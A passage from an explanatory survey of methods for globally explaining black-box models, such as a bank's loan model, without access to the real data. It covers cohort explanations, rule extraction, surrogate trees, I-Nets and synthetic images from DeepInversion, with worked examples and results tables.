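A related method, REPID, splits the inputs by feature values so that the curves within each group are more alike. For the loan model, it could split on home ownership. The analyst then knows what defines each group, whereas after clustering curves or attributions, they would still have to work out what the inputs in each cluster have in common.

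### CohEx: explaining each group by itself

The renter ended up in the debt group because SHAP compared her with all applicants, including owners. Meng and colleagues built CohEx to prevent this kind of leakage between groups, which they call cohorts. CohEx recomputes each input's explanation against a background of only the inputs in the same cohort.

If a cohort contains only renters without flags, each renter's Shapley values are z1 for income and 0 for debt and ownership, which is exactly the model's rule. An imperfect cohort still brings the attributions closer to that rule. With the income group from the table above as background, a renter's attributions would be about 0.92 × z1 for income and −0.08 × z2 for debt, instead of the original 0.8 × z1 and −0.2 × z2.

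CohEx starts from *k* randomly chosen inputs as centres and assigns every other input to the nearest one. It then repeats two steps. First, it explains each input against its own cohort and averages the explanations. Second, it adds or removes centres to reduce the loss

(1/*n*) × Σ ‖explanation of input *i* − average explanation of its cohort‖² + λ√max((*k* − *k*\*)/*n*, 0).

The second term penalises having more cohorts than the number *k*\* the user expects. CohEx stops when the loss has not fallen for a while, restarts from new random centres and keeps the best result. Each cohort contains the inputs nearest to its centre, so the cohorts are separate regions of the input space, which are easier to describe than scattered points with similar explanations.

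Meng and colleagues tested the method on the medical example, handwritten digits and a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and season. The table shows the bicycle results with four cohorts. "Spread" measures how much explanations differ within a cohort. "Leakage" measures how much a cohort's explanation changes when the researchers make the model partly random outside that cohort. Lower is better for both. "Agreement" compares the cohorts from repeated runs on the same data, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for identical groupings and about 0% for unrelated ones.

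| Method | Spread | Leakage | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 100% |
| CohEx without recomputing | 0.48 | 3.19 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 44% |

In this comparison, VINE and REPID worked from attributions instead of curves. CohEx had by far the least leakage here and in the other two tests. Its lead in spread is less impressive, because each method's spread depends on its own explanations, and recomputing explanations within a cohort tends to make them more alike. In the medical example, CohEx was the only method that found a region where family history mattered more than age. The other methods could not find it because LIME, applied against the whole dataset, scored age above family history for almost every patient.

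CohEx's weakness is low agreement between runs, which was 41% in the medical example and 33% on the digits. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the trial and error in their search for centres and leave the problem to future work. An outsider who ran CohEx once and reported four strategies might well get four different ones from a second run.

An outsider who has saved the Shapley values for each background input separately, as the previous section suggested, can recompute without more queries by averaging those values over the new cohort.

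### CFIRE: turning explanations into rules

Cohort averages are still lists of numbers, and many readers would prefer rules. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, present a method that uses local explanations to decide which features each rule should mention. It handles each possible prediction, such as "refuse", in five steps:

1. It collects the inputs for which the model makes that prediction.
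2. It explains each one and keeps the features with more than 1% of the total attribution.
3. It finds sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of these inputs. To avoid listing every subset, it leaves out any set that it could enlarge without losing an input.
4. For each set, it draws the smallest box around the relevant inputs, giving each feature a lower and an upper limit. If the box includes too many inputs with other predictions, a small decision tree divides it.
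5. It chooses boxes one at a time, always taking the one that covers the most remaining inputs, until they cover as many as possible.

The third step would work well for the loan model's flags if the inputs resembled the bank's real applicants. Since "paper application" is never important without "address not verified", the method would leave out "paper application" on its own and keep the pair. The 1% threshold is riskier for an outsider, because drawing each feature independently turns both flags on in only 0.25% of inputs.

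Two equally accurate models can make the same prediction for different reasons, so an explanation method's success with one model may be luck. Müller and colleagues therefore trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets and explained all 700. They compared CFIRE with Anchors, which finds a rule for one input at a time by adding conditions until the rule is accurate enough near that input. They limited one version of Anchors to as many rules as CFIRE used and let another use as many as it needed. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how well the rules match the model's predictions, with the average number of rules in brackets. HELOC contains data on home-equity credit, and AutoUniv is a dataset on which the networks were right only 42% of the time.

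| Dataset | CFIRE | Anchors, same number of rules | Anchors, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 0.93 (4.4) | 0.71 (4.1) | 0.90 (5.6) |
| HELOC | 0.86 (14.0) | 0.56 (14.0) | 0.89 (68.5) |
| Wine | 0.66 (4.3) | 0.50 (4.3) | 0.87 (10.4) |
| AutoUniv | 0.41 (24.8) | 0.40 (24.8) | 0.54 (43.9) |

The HELOC result is the most useful for someone explaining a credit model, since 14 rules did almost as well as 68. The other rows show that some models are hard to describe briefly. For 687 of the 700 networks, CFIRE produced at least one rule for every class and had better-than-chance precision overall. Anchors failed to do so for 564 networks with the limit and for 65 without it.

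Müller and colleagues also ran CFIRE with three different local explainers: Kernel SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. For one network trained on the blood-donor data, the rules from two of them were as follows:

| Explainer | Predicts no donation if | Predicts a donation if | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Amount is 250 to 4,250 | Recency is 1 to 4 and amount is 1,250 to 8,500 | 0.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | Recency is 0 to 23 and time is 2 to 98 | Amount is 4,625 to 8,500 | 0.895 |

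The explainers differ on whether recency matters for predicting a donation or for predicting no donation. A high F1 score doesn't show which is right, because both sets of rules fit about equally well. This is the identifiability problem from the first section, and it is probably worse than usual here because the four features of the blood-donor data are so closely related that a rule about one can often replace a rule about another.

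CFIRE deals with the disagreement between explainers by using whichever one gives the most accurate rules on the inputs CFIRE received. That is a sensible way to choose a predictor, and no explainer was best for every network. But an analyst who wants to know what the model relies on should look at all three sets of rules and be suspicious of any feature that appears in only one.

### ExplainReduce: keeping a few formulas

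A LIME explanation is a small formula that can also predict the model's score for other inputs. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses this to avoid choosing a distance measure between explanations. It starts with several hundred local formulas and keeps the few that together best predict the model's scores.

It measures a set of formulas in two ways. Coverage is the share of inputs for which at least one formula in the set predicts the model's score with an error of no more than ε. The average loss is the mean error when each input uses the formula that fits it best. The "balanced" version maximises

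λ × coverage + (1 − λ) × (fall in average loss / initial average loss),

with λ = 0.5. It adds one formula at a time, always choosing the one that raises this total most. Finding the best possible set would take far too long, but mathematicians have proved that this shortcut reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

With narrow neighbourhoods, LIME assigns the formula z1 to nearly every renter without flags, −z2 to nearly every owner, and the constant −3 to applicants with both flags on. Three formulas are then enough to describe the loan model, while one, z1 − z2, is enough for the rival bank's. ExplainReduce therefore distinguishes the two cases that looked alike when we compared attributions.

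Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets, half for predicting numbers and half for predicting categories. They generated one dataset from four groups, each with its own linear formula. The method assigned most of these inputs to the right group, and its four formulas were close to the real ones. In many of the other tests, about five formulas predicted new data as well as all 500 did. Starting with a random sample of 500 local explanations was usually enough, so an outsider with a limited number of queries does not need to explain all 10,000 inputs.

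The results are worse on Adult, the income data. A single linear formula for everyone predicted new cases better than the full collection of local explanations, even though it was within the error limit for only about 60% of people. This may be because nothing indicates which local formula applies to a new person. The researchers used the formula of the most similar person in the original data, which can easily be the wrong one.

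Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores where in the data each formula is used, and this is its main gap as an explanation. "The score is either z1, −z2 or −3" is a poor summary of the loan model without the conditions for each formula. Matching each input to its best formula doesn't always show which one applies, because an applicant with z1 = 1 and z2 = −1 fits the first two equally well. An outsider could fit a small decision tree to the assignments. For the loan model, the tree should split on the flags and on ownership.

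### Replacing the real data with synthetic inputs

In the original work, these methods ran on real data or on data generated to stand in for it. The calculations don't need the true outcomes, such as whether a customer repaid a loan, so in principle an outsider could supply synthetic inputs instead.

| Method | What it groups | What it returns | What changes with synthetic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
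| SpRAy | Heat maps or attributions | Clusters to inspect | Needs an explainer that works from queries if the weights are secret |
| VINE | Response curves | Clusters of curves | Each curve needs only queries, but the share of each cluster depends on the draws |
| CohEx | Inputs and attributions together | Regions with an average attribution | The draws also serve as the background, so they affect the attributions too |
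| CFIRE | Sets of important features | Rules with upper and lower limits | The limits enclose invented inputs, including impossible ones |
| ExplainReduce | Formulas, by what they predict | A few formulas | Formulas that fit only impossible inputs can take up places in the set |

The earlier method that clusters minimal sets of sufficient input values would have much the same problem as VINE, because the values may come from an applicant who could not exist.

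A bad sampler can distort the clusters' shares more than the clusters themselves. For the loan model, clustering with independent draws found the right three groups but got the size of one wrong. An analyst should therefore present the shares as shares of the synthetic inputs.

### How many clusters, and whether they return

Every method leaves the number of clusters partly to the user. SpRAy relies on a jump in the eigenvalues, but real data may have several small jumps or none. CohEx takes an expected number as input. With ExplainReduce, the user can plot the error against the number of formulas and stop where the curve flattens. On most of the datasets it flattened at around five formulas, which probably reflects how quickly extra formulas stop helping as much as the number of separate mechanisms in the model.

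Too many clusters usually do less harm than too few. An analyst who sees two clusters for source tags can merge them after looking at the pictures. If the algorithm merges the tag with the riding scenery, the tag may be too faint in the average heat map for anyone to notice. Delzer and Bender tested an easy case with handwritten digits, in which they coloured half of the zeros red and left all the other digits white. SpRAy separated the zeros that the model recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. They report that it struggled in wider tests with complex features and with groups of very unequal size.

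Running the algorithm again on the same inputs is a weak test of stability. REPID scored 100% on the bicycle data and the digits, but any method that builds its tree without random choices will always give the same result on the same inputs. An outsider learns more by changing something that should not matter. New draws from the same feature statistics show whether the clusters depend on a few chance inputs, a second explainer shows whether they depend on the attribution method, and a different assumed correlation between features shows whether they depend on the sampler. For the loan model, the income and debt clusters should appear every time, while the flag cluster would grow from 25 inputs to 500 as the assumed correlation between the flags rose from 0 to 1.

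## Trees, rules and surrogates learned without data

Clustering needs thousands of local explanations before the outsider can summarise anything. A more direct approach is to train a surrogate on the synthetic inputs and the bank model's answers to them. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a series of questions about an input with an answer at the end of each path. Each question is called a split, and each end point is called a leaf.

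Standard algorithms grow a tree from the top, each time choosing the split that best separates the different answers. If the loan model has both flags off and income, debt and ownership are independent, the model approves half of applicants, so the uncertainty about its answer is 1 bit. Knowing whether income is above average cuts this to 0.72 bits, and knowing whether debt is below average cuts it to 0.88. Knowing only ownership leaves it at 1 bit, because the model approves half of owners and half of renters.

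The tree therefore splits on income first, then on ownership in both branches, then on debt for the owners. It has five splits and is always right, but a tree that started with ownership would need only three. So even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can use more splits than necessary to express the model's rules.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN to solve a problem with ordinary tree learning. Each split divides the examples, so the lower splits rest on very few of them. With 303 heart patients, a split four levels down may depend on about 20. But a trained network can label as many new inputs as anyone cares to invent, so TREPAN makes up the shortfall with queries:

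1. It labels the network's training examples with the network's own predictions and puts them all in a single leaf.
2. It picks the leaf where a split could raise fidelity most. The measure is the share of inputs that reach the leaf, times the share of those on which the tree is wrong.
3. It invents inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, until it has at least 1,000 examples there.
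4. It chooses the best split for these examples.
5. It checks each new leaf with further queries and closes it if nearly all inputs there get the same answer.
6. It returns to step 2, and stops when no open leaves remain or the tree has 15 splits.

In step 2, a leaf reached by 40% of inputs and wrong for 10% of them scores 0.04. A leaf reached by 5% of inputs and wrong for 60% of them scores 0.03, so it comes later.

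The splits can combine several conditions. An "m-of-n" split holds if at least *m* of its *n* conditions hold. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one. For the loan model, it could start from "paper application" and arrive at "2 of {paper application, address not verified}", which is the flag rule.

TREPAN used the real training data both as its starting set and to estimate each feature's marginal distribution, from which it drew synthetic inputs. It counted frequencies for categorical features and fitted a smooth curve for numeric ones. Feature statistics are enough to draw these inputs, so someone without the training data could run TREPAN by using synthetic inputs as the starting set too.

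The outsider would then lose the only part of the procedure that contained real combinations of values. Suppose the tree has split on "paper application". Every real applicant on the "yes" side also has an unverified address, but only 5% of the invented ones do. TREPAN's rule for closing leaves is also a problem. With Craven and Shavlik's settings, it closes a leaf once there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of inputs there get the same answer. When features are drawn independently, the model approves 99.75% of renters with above-average income, so TREPAN would close that leaf without testing the flags.

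The table shows TREPAN's results with the real data. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples predicted correctly, and C4.5 is a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data, without a network.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
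| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 splits, compared with 155 for C4.5's. TREPAN also works on models other than neural networks, because it needs only their outputs. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) applied it to groups of networks that predict together, to a network that forecasts exchange rates, and to one that controls elevators.

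### Dividing up the input space

In *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations*, Becker, Burkart and colleagues map a model's predictions region by region, using only the range of each feature and queries to the model. They halve every feature's range, which divides the input space into boxes, and query the model at a few random points in each box. If all the predictions agree, the box gets that label. Otherwise, they divide the box again.

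The number of boxes doubles with every feature, so 15 features give 32,768 boxes after the first cut. Becker and colleagues report that the method becomes impractical at around 12 to 15 features. It can also miss small regions. Their illustration uses six points per box, which gives a 74% chance of missing a region that fills 5% of a box.

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) splits the feature space only where the model's behaviour changes. It queries the model at points from a Sobol sequence, which fills the space more evenly than random draws, and fits one linear formula to all the scores. If the formula explains less than 95% of the variation in the scores, GLEAMS splits the space in two and fits a new formula on each side. It repeats this until every formula fits well enough or too few points remain.

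To find the best place to cut, GLEAMS uses the formula's errors. For each feature, it sorts the *n* points by that feature and computes a running total,

*B* = (1/√*n*) × Σ (error at point *i*) × (1, *x*ᵢ) / σ²,

where *x*ᵢ contains the feature values of point *i* and σ² is the average squared error. If one formula suits the whole region, positive and negative errors keep cancelling out and *B* stays small. If the model's behaviour changes somewhere, the errors build up and *B* peaks there. GLEAMS cuts at the highest peak over all features.

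In a small example, four points at *x* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 have scores 0, 0, 1 and 1. The best-fitting line is 0.4*x* − 0.5, and its errors are 0.1, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.1. The running totals of the errors are 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and 0, and those of the errors times *x* are 0.1, −0.5, 0.4 and 0. The absolute values of the two totals add up to 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0. This sum is largest after the second point, so GLEAMS cuts between 2 and 3, where the score jumps.

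Once the map is built, it can explain any input locally by giving the formula for that input's region, without querying the model again, whereas LIME has to query the model for each new case. GLEAMS would suit the loan model very well, except that it assumes every feature is continuous. An outsider could work around this by running it separately for each of the eight combinations of ownership and the two flags, since the loan model uses a single formula within each. A model with many categorical features would have too many combinations for this.

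GLEAMS recovered two simple test models that consisted of linear pieces. Its results on real datasets were mixed, and the table shows those for neural networks. "Order" measures whether features with larger attributions also change the output more when they vary within the input's region, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. "Recall" was measured on models that could use only some of the features, and is the share of those features that the method ranked at the top.

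| Dataset | SHAP: order, recall | LIME: order, recall | GLEAMS: order, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.51, 0.80 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| House prices | 0.82, 0.69 | 0.63, 0.74 | −0.19, 0.58 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.55, 0.80 | 0.26, 0.77 | 0.01, 0.60 |

Visani and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the last two datasets to their larger number of features. They expect more query points to help but did not have time to test this. Neither measure in the table shows fidelity, which is how well the map predicts the model's output.

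GLEAMS measures a feature's overall importance by its average absolute slope, with each region weighted by its volume. Like uniform draws, this can misrepresent a bank's customers, because most of the volume may cover incomes that hardly anyone has. An outsider who knows each feature's quantiles could instead weight each region by its estimated share of customers, assuming the features are independent.

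### I-Nets: from weights to a tree

Every method so far depends on which inputs the outsider submits. Marton and colleagues avoid this with the Interpretation Net, or I-Net, a second neural network that takes a model's weights as input and outputs a decision tree. It needs no data or queries at the time of explanation, but it does need the weights, so it suits a company that releases a model and keeps its records private. An outsider with only query access would first have to train a copy of the model, which again requires choosing inputs.

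To train an I-Net, the researchers need many networks to practise on, each with its own invented dataset. They build each dataset one feature at a time:

1. They choose one of five families of distributions at random, such as the normal or the Poisson.
2. They choose two random versions of it, for example two normal distributions with different means and spreads.
3. They draw a random number of the values from the first version and the rest from the second.
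4. They assign the first half of the rows to class 0 and the second half to class 1.

In a dataset of 1,000 rows, if 700 of a feature's values come from the first version, class 0 gets 500 of them, and class 1 gets the other 200 plus 300 from the second version. The feature then helps to tell the classes apart, but not perfectly. The researchers discard datasets in which a single linear formula separates the classes, then train a network on each remaining dataset and record its weights.

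The I-Net learns from these weights without examples of correct trees. It produces a tree for each practice network, and training compares the tree's predictions with the network's on the network's own training data. The penalty for each row is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the tree assigns to the network's prediction. The penalty is about 0.1 if *p* = 0.9 and 2.3 if *p* = 0.1. Because the rows come from each network's training data, the I-Net learns to produce trees that match the networks in the regions where those data lie.

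The I-Net outputs a tree as a fixed-length list of numbers. Each split has one number per feature, which together determine the feature to split on, and one threshold per feature. The split uses only the chosen feature's threshold. Each leaf has one number, the probability of class 1. A tree three levels deep has 7 splits and 8 leaves, so with 23 features the list has 7 × (23 + 23) + 8 = 330 numbers.

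I-Nets can also produce soft decision trees, in which every split uses a weighted sum of all features. These trees are more faithful to the network but harder to read.

### How well I-Nets did

Marton and colleagues tested I-Nets on eight real datasets, mostly from banking and medicine, and measured fidelity on real held-out records. Each rival tree was trained on 10,000 synthetic inputs. Some inputs were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, some from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and some, labeled "mixed", from the same families of random distributions that generated the I-Net's practice data. The fidelity figures for the rival trees are averages over ten trials.

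| Dataset (features) | I-Net | Mixed draws | Uniform draws | Normal draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical insurance (9) | 82.7% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.8% |
| Breast cancer, original (9) | 97.1% | 83.6% | 39.4% | 31.9% |
| Heart disease (13) | 73.3% | 74.7% | 85.7% | 80.3% |
| Cervical cancer (15) | 84.7% | 65.4% | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| Credit-card default (23) | 75.8% | 69.2% | 74.8% | 34.3% |
| Average of all 8 | 86.2% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 59.7% |
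| Average of all 8, soft trees | 92.1% | 76.1% | 82.8% | 51.3% |

The I-Net came first on six of the eight datasets with each kind of tree. Inventing more inputs did not help its rivals.

The credit-default data are the paper's main example. The first section's false rule about payments above 373,000 came from a tree trained on mixed draws. The I-Net's tree is much more sensible, predicting default if last month's payment was at least three months late and no default otherwise. In the real data, 71% of clients with such a delay defaulted, compared with 22% of all clients.

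In this example, the I-Net's tree agrees with the network hardly more often than a tree that always answers "no default" would. The tree with the false rule predicted default for all but 7 of the 30,000 clients and agreed with the network on 25.3% of them, so the network must have predicted default for about a quarter of clients. Always answering "no default" would then give a fidelity of about 75%, compared with the I-Net's 75.8%. The false rule seems to have come from an unusually bad draw, since mixed draws averaged 69.2% on this dataset. But an outsider who makes only one draw and has no real records to check it against couldn't tell that it was bad.

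The breast-cancer result is much stronger. With samples drawn from a normal distribution, the competing tree scored exactly 31.9% in all ten trials, presumably because it predicted the same class for every patient. Predicting the other class for every patient would have scored 68.1%, still far below the I-Net's 97.1%.

The normal draws were a weak baseline, though, because I-Nets assume features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and only 34% of values from this normal distribution fall in that range. With nine features, about one input in 16,000 would have all its values in range, so a typical set of 10,000 would contain none. More importantly, Marton and colleagues did not test draws from the real feature statistics. Uniform draws use only the features' ranges, and better statistics would probably narrow the gap. The I-Net's score also never varied over the ten trials, so there was apparently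 only one network per dataset, and eight networks are few for a general conclusion.

### What I-Nets depend on

I-Nets rely on assumptions about the practice data instead of assumptions about the inputs. An earlier version drew the practice data uniformly and labelled them with random trees. Its average fidelity on the same eight datasets was 50.7%, compared with 86.2% for the later version, and on one set of loan data it was 13.1%, compared with 100%. The difference was smaller for soft trees, at 86.4% compared with 92.1%.

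The newer practice data still differ from a bank's records because any two features are related only through their positions in the list of rows. Few practice networks would therefore have learned from features that always coincide, as the loan flags do. An outsider with the bank's feature statistics could at least give the practice data the same marginal distributions, and one who also had the correlations could match the records more closely.

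The I-Net also receives the weights as one long list in which each position has a fixed meaning. A network with more features or layers has a longer list, so it would need a new I-Net and a new collection of practice networks. The same network can also be written as many different lists, because reordering the units inside a layer changes the list but not the network's behaviour. A network with ten units in its middle layer has 3.6 million equivalent lists. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that a better representation of the weights would help. They also note that their I-Nets always output a full tree, which limits its depth because each further level doubles the number of leaves. Their tests used at most 23 features.

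### Merging rules from several data holders

Sometimes the people who hold the data can build the surrogates themselves. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records, so the central server has a model but no data with which to explain it. Haffar, Naretto and colleagues, in *GLOR-FLEX*, have each organisation do part of the work:

1. Each organisation runs TREPAN on its own version of the model, using its own records, and limits the depth of the tree.
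2. It turns every path from the top of the tree to a leaf into an if-then rule.
3. It fits a mixture of bell curves to its records and draws 1,000 synthetic ones.
4. It sends the rules and the synthetic records to the server.
5. The server merges similar rules with a method called GLocalX, using the synthetic records to judge which merged rules to keep.

Haffar and colleagues keep the trees private because a tree could reveal information about the records used to build it. But a complete set of path rules contains the same thresholds as the tree, so most of the protection must come from limiting the tree's depth. The synthetic records also carry risks, as tests by Stadler and colleagues showed. Haffar and colleagues leave measuring privacy to future work.

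They tested the method with four organisations that each held a random quarter of the data. For comparison, they had the server build a single TREPAN tree from the synthetic records alone. The merged figures below use the lowest setting they recommend for the server's rule filter.

| Dataset | Merged rules: fidelity | Merged rules: number | Server's tree: fidelity | Server's tree: number of rules |
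|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85% | 1,174 | 64% | 31 |
| Physical activity | 77% | 4,223 | 69% | 27 |
| Artificial data | 96% | 66 | 88% | 31 |

The merged rules are more faithful, but 4,223 rules are too many for a person to read. Haffar and colleagues reply that a complex network needs many rules. On Adult, however, merging also reached 85% fidelity with only 70 rules when each organisation held mostly one class of records. Four trees of depth five have at most 128 leaves in total, so the merging procedure presumably produced the 1,174 rules in the other case by cutting rules into pieces.

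The server's tree is closer to what an outsider could build. It scored 64% on Adult, against about 90% for the trees that each organisation built from real records. The outsider's synthetic inputs might be better or worse than the server's. The server's mixture of bell curves preserves some correlations, but Haffar and colleagues had recoded Adult's categories as numbers, and a bell curve easily produces values between two categories.

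### Finding the few features that matter

A tree with hundreds of leaves may be faithful to the model but useless to a reader. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for a much shorter explanation, a set of at most *k* features that nearly determines the model's answer. To score a set, they draw a random input, then a second with the same values for the chosen features and new random values for the rest. The set's relevance is the probability that the model gives both inputs the same answer.

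Koriche and Bounia assume that the features are independent, that each has a limited number of possible values and that every value has some chance of occurring. An outsider who draws each feature independently from its statistics gets this distribution, except that numbers must first be sorted into bins. They drew inputs this way in their tests on real data.

Independence makes relevance easy to calculate. Code each yes/no feature and each answer as +1 or −1. For the loan model without flags, let *I* = +1 mean above-average income, *D* = +1 below-average debt, *H* = +1 home ownership and an answer of +1 approval. The answer is then

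½*I* + ½*D* − ½*HI* + ½*HD*.

For an owner, *H* = 1 and the terms with *I* cancel, which leaves *D*. For a renter, *H* = −1 and only *I* remains. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that half of applicants own their home. If a feature gets a new random value, every product that contains it averages to zero. Koriche and Bounia prove that, as a result,

relevance = ½ × (1 + the sum of the squared coefficients of all products that use only the chosen features).

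Each squared coefficient here is ¼. Income alone therefore has a relevance of 62.5%, and ownership alone has 50%, the same as choosing no features. Income and ownership together have 75%, and all three features have 100%. Ownership matters only in combination with other features, which is why the ordinary tree algorithm did not start with it. The formula still holds when the values are not equally likely, but the products need rescaling.

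Their algorithm searches for the large coefficients, skipping groups of coefficients whose squares add up to too little. It then discards features that contribute almost nothing and tries every set of up to *k* of the remaining ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the relevance of the set it returns is within ε of the best possible. The running time grows polynomially with the number of features if *k*, ε and the number of values per feature stay fixed. The guarantee covers any model with yes/no answers, even if the outsider can only query it.

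A simpler, "greedy" method adds one feature at a time, always the one that helps most. Koriche and Bounia designed a test to make it fail, in which one feature helps a little by itself and the others help only once all of them are in the set. The greedy method stopped after the first feature in 28 of 30 runs with *k* of 3 or more, while their method found the complete set every time.

The greedy method missed the best set less often on real models. On nine real datasets with 8 to 20 features, the new method found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211. But the greedy method was never more than 1.8 percentage points below the best relevance, and it finished in under a second. The new method took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features on the datasets for which the paper gives times.

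The algorithm needs too many queries for most outsiders. With 20 yes/no features and sets of three, it makes about 2 billion, even when the sample size is a hundredth of what the proof requires. Those features have only about a million possible combinations, so an outsider could query them all and calculate every relevance exactly. The guarantee is also loose. Relevance never falls below 50%, and with the ε of 0.35 used in the tests, a set with a relevance of 65% could satisfy the guarantee even if another set reached 100%.

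Assuming that features are independent affects what relevance means. In the loan model, leaving out the two flags lowers relevance by 0.25 percentage points under independent draws, but by 4.75 points if the flags coincide as they do in the bank's data. On the Compas reoffending data, the best set of three features was "over 31", "more than two prior offences" and "in the under-25 age category". Two of the three are about age, and independent draws include people who are both over 31 and under 25. Koriche and Bounia leave dependent features to future work. Until then, an outsider who notices the overlap can combine the two age features into one before starting.

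## Image and text models: invented pictures and prompts

Feature statistics describe most of the loan model well but fail on one combination of flags. In a photograph, nearly everything that matters is in how the pixels combine. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 features, each the brightness of one colour at one pixel. An object can appear almost anywhere in the frame, so the statistics of one pixel look much like those of the next. An outsider who sampled every pixel independently would get coloured static.

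Correlations help less with images than with tables. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 4.7 million pairs of features, and a 224 × 224 one, a common size for image classifiers, has about 11 billion. Drawing from all those correlations would make neighbouring pixels similar, but the result would be blurry patches of colour with no horses or trucks. Text has the same problem. Word frequencies show how often "not" and "good" occur in product reviews, but words drawn one at a time don't form sentences that a customer would write.

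Researchers have found two substitutes. They can take more informative statistics from inside the network, or use a generator that others have trained on different pictures or texts.

### Statistics stored inside the network

An image classifier is usually a network of many layers. Each layer computes numbers called activations, which measure how strongly some pattern is present. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to more complex shapes. Many networks also contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the activations. During training, these layers record a running mean and variance for each channel, a set of activations that measure the same pattern across the picture. These means and variances stay in the finished model.

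Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used them to invent pictures, with a method called DeepInversion. It starts from random pixels and a chosen class *y*, such as "horse". It then leaves the network's weights alone and changes the pictures *x* by gradient descent to reduce

*L*(*x*, *y*) + *R*(*x*) + α × Σ (‖μₗ(*x*) − *m*ₗ‖ + ‖σ²ₗ(*x*) − *v*ₗ‖),

summed over the layers *l*. *L* is small when the network is confident that the picture shows *y*. *R* penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The sum compares the means μₗ and variances σ²ₗ of a batch of invented pictures with the stored values *m*ₗ and *v*ₗ, and α sets how much this counts.

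Suppose a layer has two channels with stored means of 0.5 and 1.0. If the invented batch has means of 0.8 and 0.6, the differences are 0.3 and −0.4, which add √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 to the total. Only the batch as a whole has to match, so the pictures in it can differ from one another.

These statistics still describe one quantity at a time, without correlations. They contain more information than pixel statistics because each later activation already combines many pixels. Suppose the bank's model were a network with an internal unit that is 1 when both loan flags are on and 0 otherwise. That unit's stored mean would be about 0.05, the figure missing from the bank's page. Reading it requires the weights, so DeepInversion doesn't work with only query access. A company that releases a network of this kind but withholds its data still releases these statistics, perhaps without realising it.

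### Testing the invented pictures

Yin and colleagues tested the pictures by using them to copy a network. They ran a trained "teacher" network on the invented pictures, then trained a "student" network from random starting weights to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The table shows the student's accuracy on real pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. Each row adds one term to the row above.

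| What the pictures had to satisfy | VGG-11 student (teacher 92.34%) | ResNet-18 student (teacher 95.42%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher confident of the class | 13.55% | 13.61% |
| Smoothness and pixel limits | 36.59% | 29.98% |
| Stored means and variances (DeepInversion) | 84.16% | 91.43% |
| Disagreement between teacher and student | 90.78% | 93.26% |

The stored statistics made by far the largest difference. The last row is Adaptive DeepInversion, an extension that favours pictures for which the teacher and student give different answers, so that each new batch covers something the student has not yet learned.

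A student with 90.78% accuracy can still differ from its teacher quite often. The student is wrong on 9.22% of pictures and the teacher on 7.66%. They would disagree on 16.88% of pictures if they made their mistakes on different ones, and on only 1.56% if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible. The student's fidelity is therefore between 83.1% and 98.4%. Like the teacher, the student is also an opaque network. The result suggests that invented pictures could replace real ones as inputs for an explainer such as SpRAy, although Yin and colleagues did not try this.

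Invented pictures did less well on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. After equally long training, a student taught with 140,000 invented pictures reached 68.0%, while one taught with 127,000 ordinary photographs from a different public collection reached 72.3%. The teacher scored 77.26%. Longer training with the invented pictures raised the student's score to 73.8%, but suitable photographs are probably a better starting point for an outsider who can download them. People explaining loan models rarely have that option, because bank customers' records usually can't be downloaded.

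The invented pictures also tend to have similar colours and simple backgrounds, such as plain green for grass. Yin and colleagues think the network may keep only the information required to recognise the object, or that the random starting pixels may be the cause. This is a problem for an explainer, because SpRAy found its source tags and blue padding in backgrounds. The method also produces few borderline cases, because the network has to classify every picture with high confidence.

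### Grouping neurons with DORA

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, used synthetic pictures to find out what a network has learned. Their method groups neurons, the individual units inside a network, and also needs the weights:

1. For each neuron in a chosen layer, it generates a few pictures that activate the neuron as strongly as possible, starting from noise.
2. It shows these pictures to the other neurons and records their average activations.
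3. It computes a distance between every two neurons from these averages.
4. It draws a map on which neurons with similar responses lie close together, and searches for outliers.

For two neurons *i* and *j*, let *r*ᵢⱼ contain their average activations on *i*'s pictures and *r*ⱼᵢ those on *j*'s. The distance is

*d* = √((1 − cos θ) / 2),

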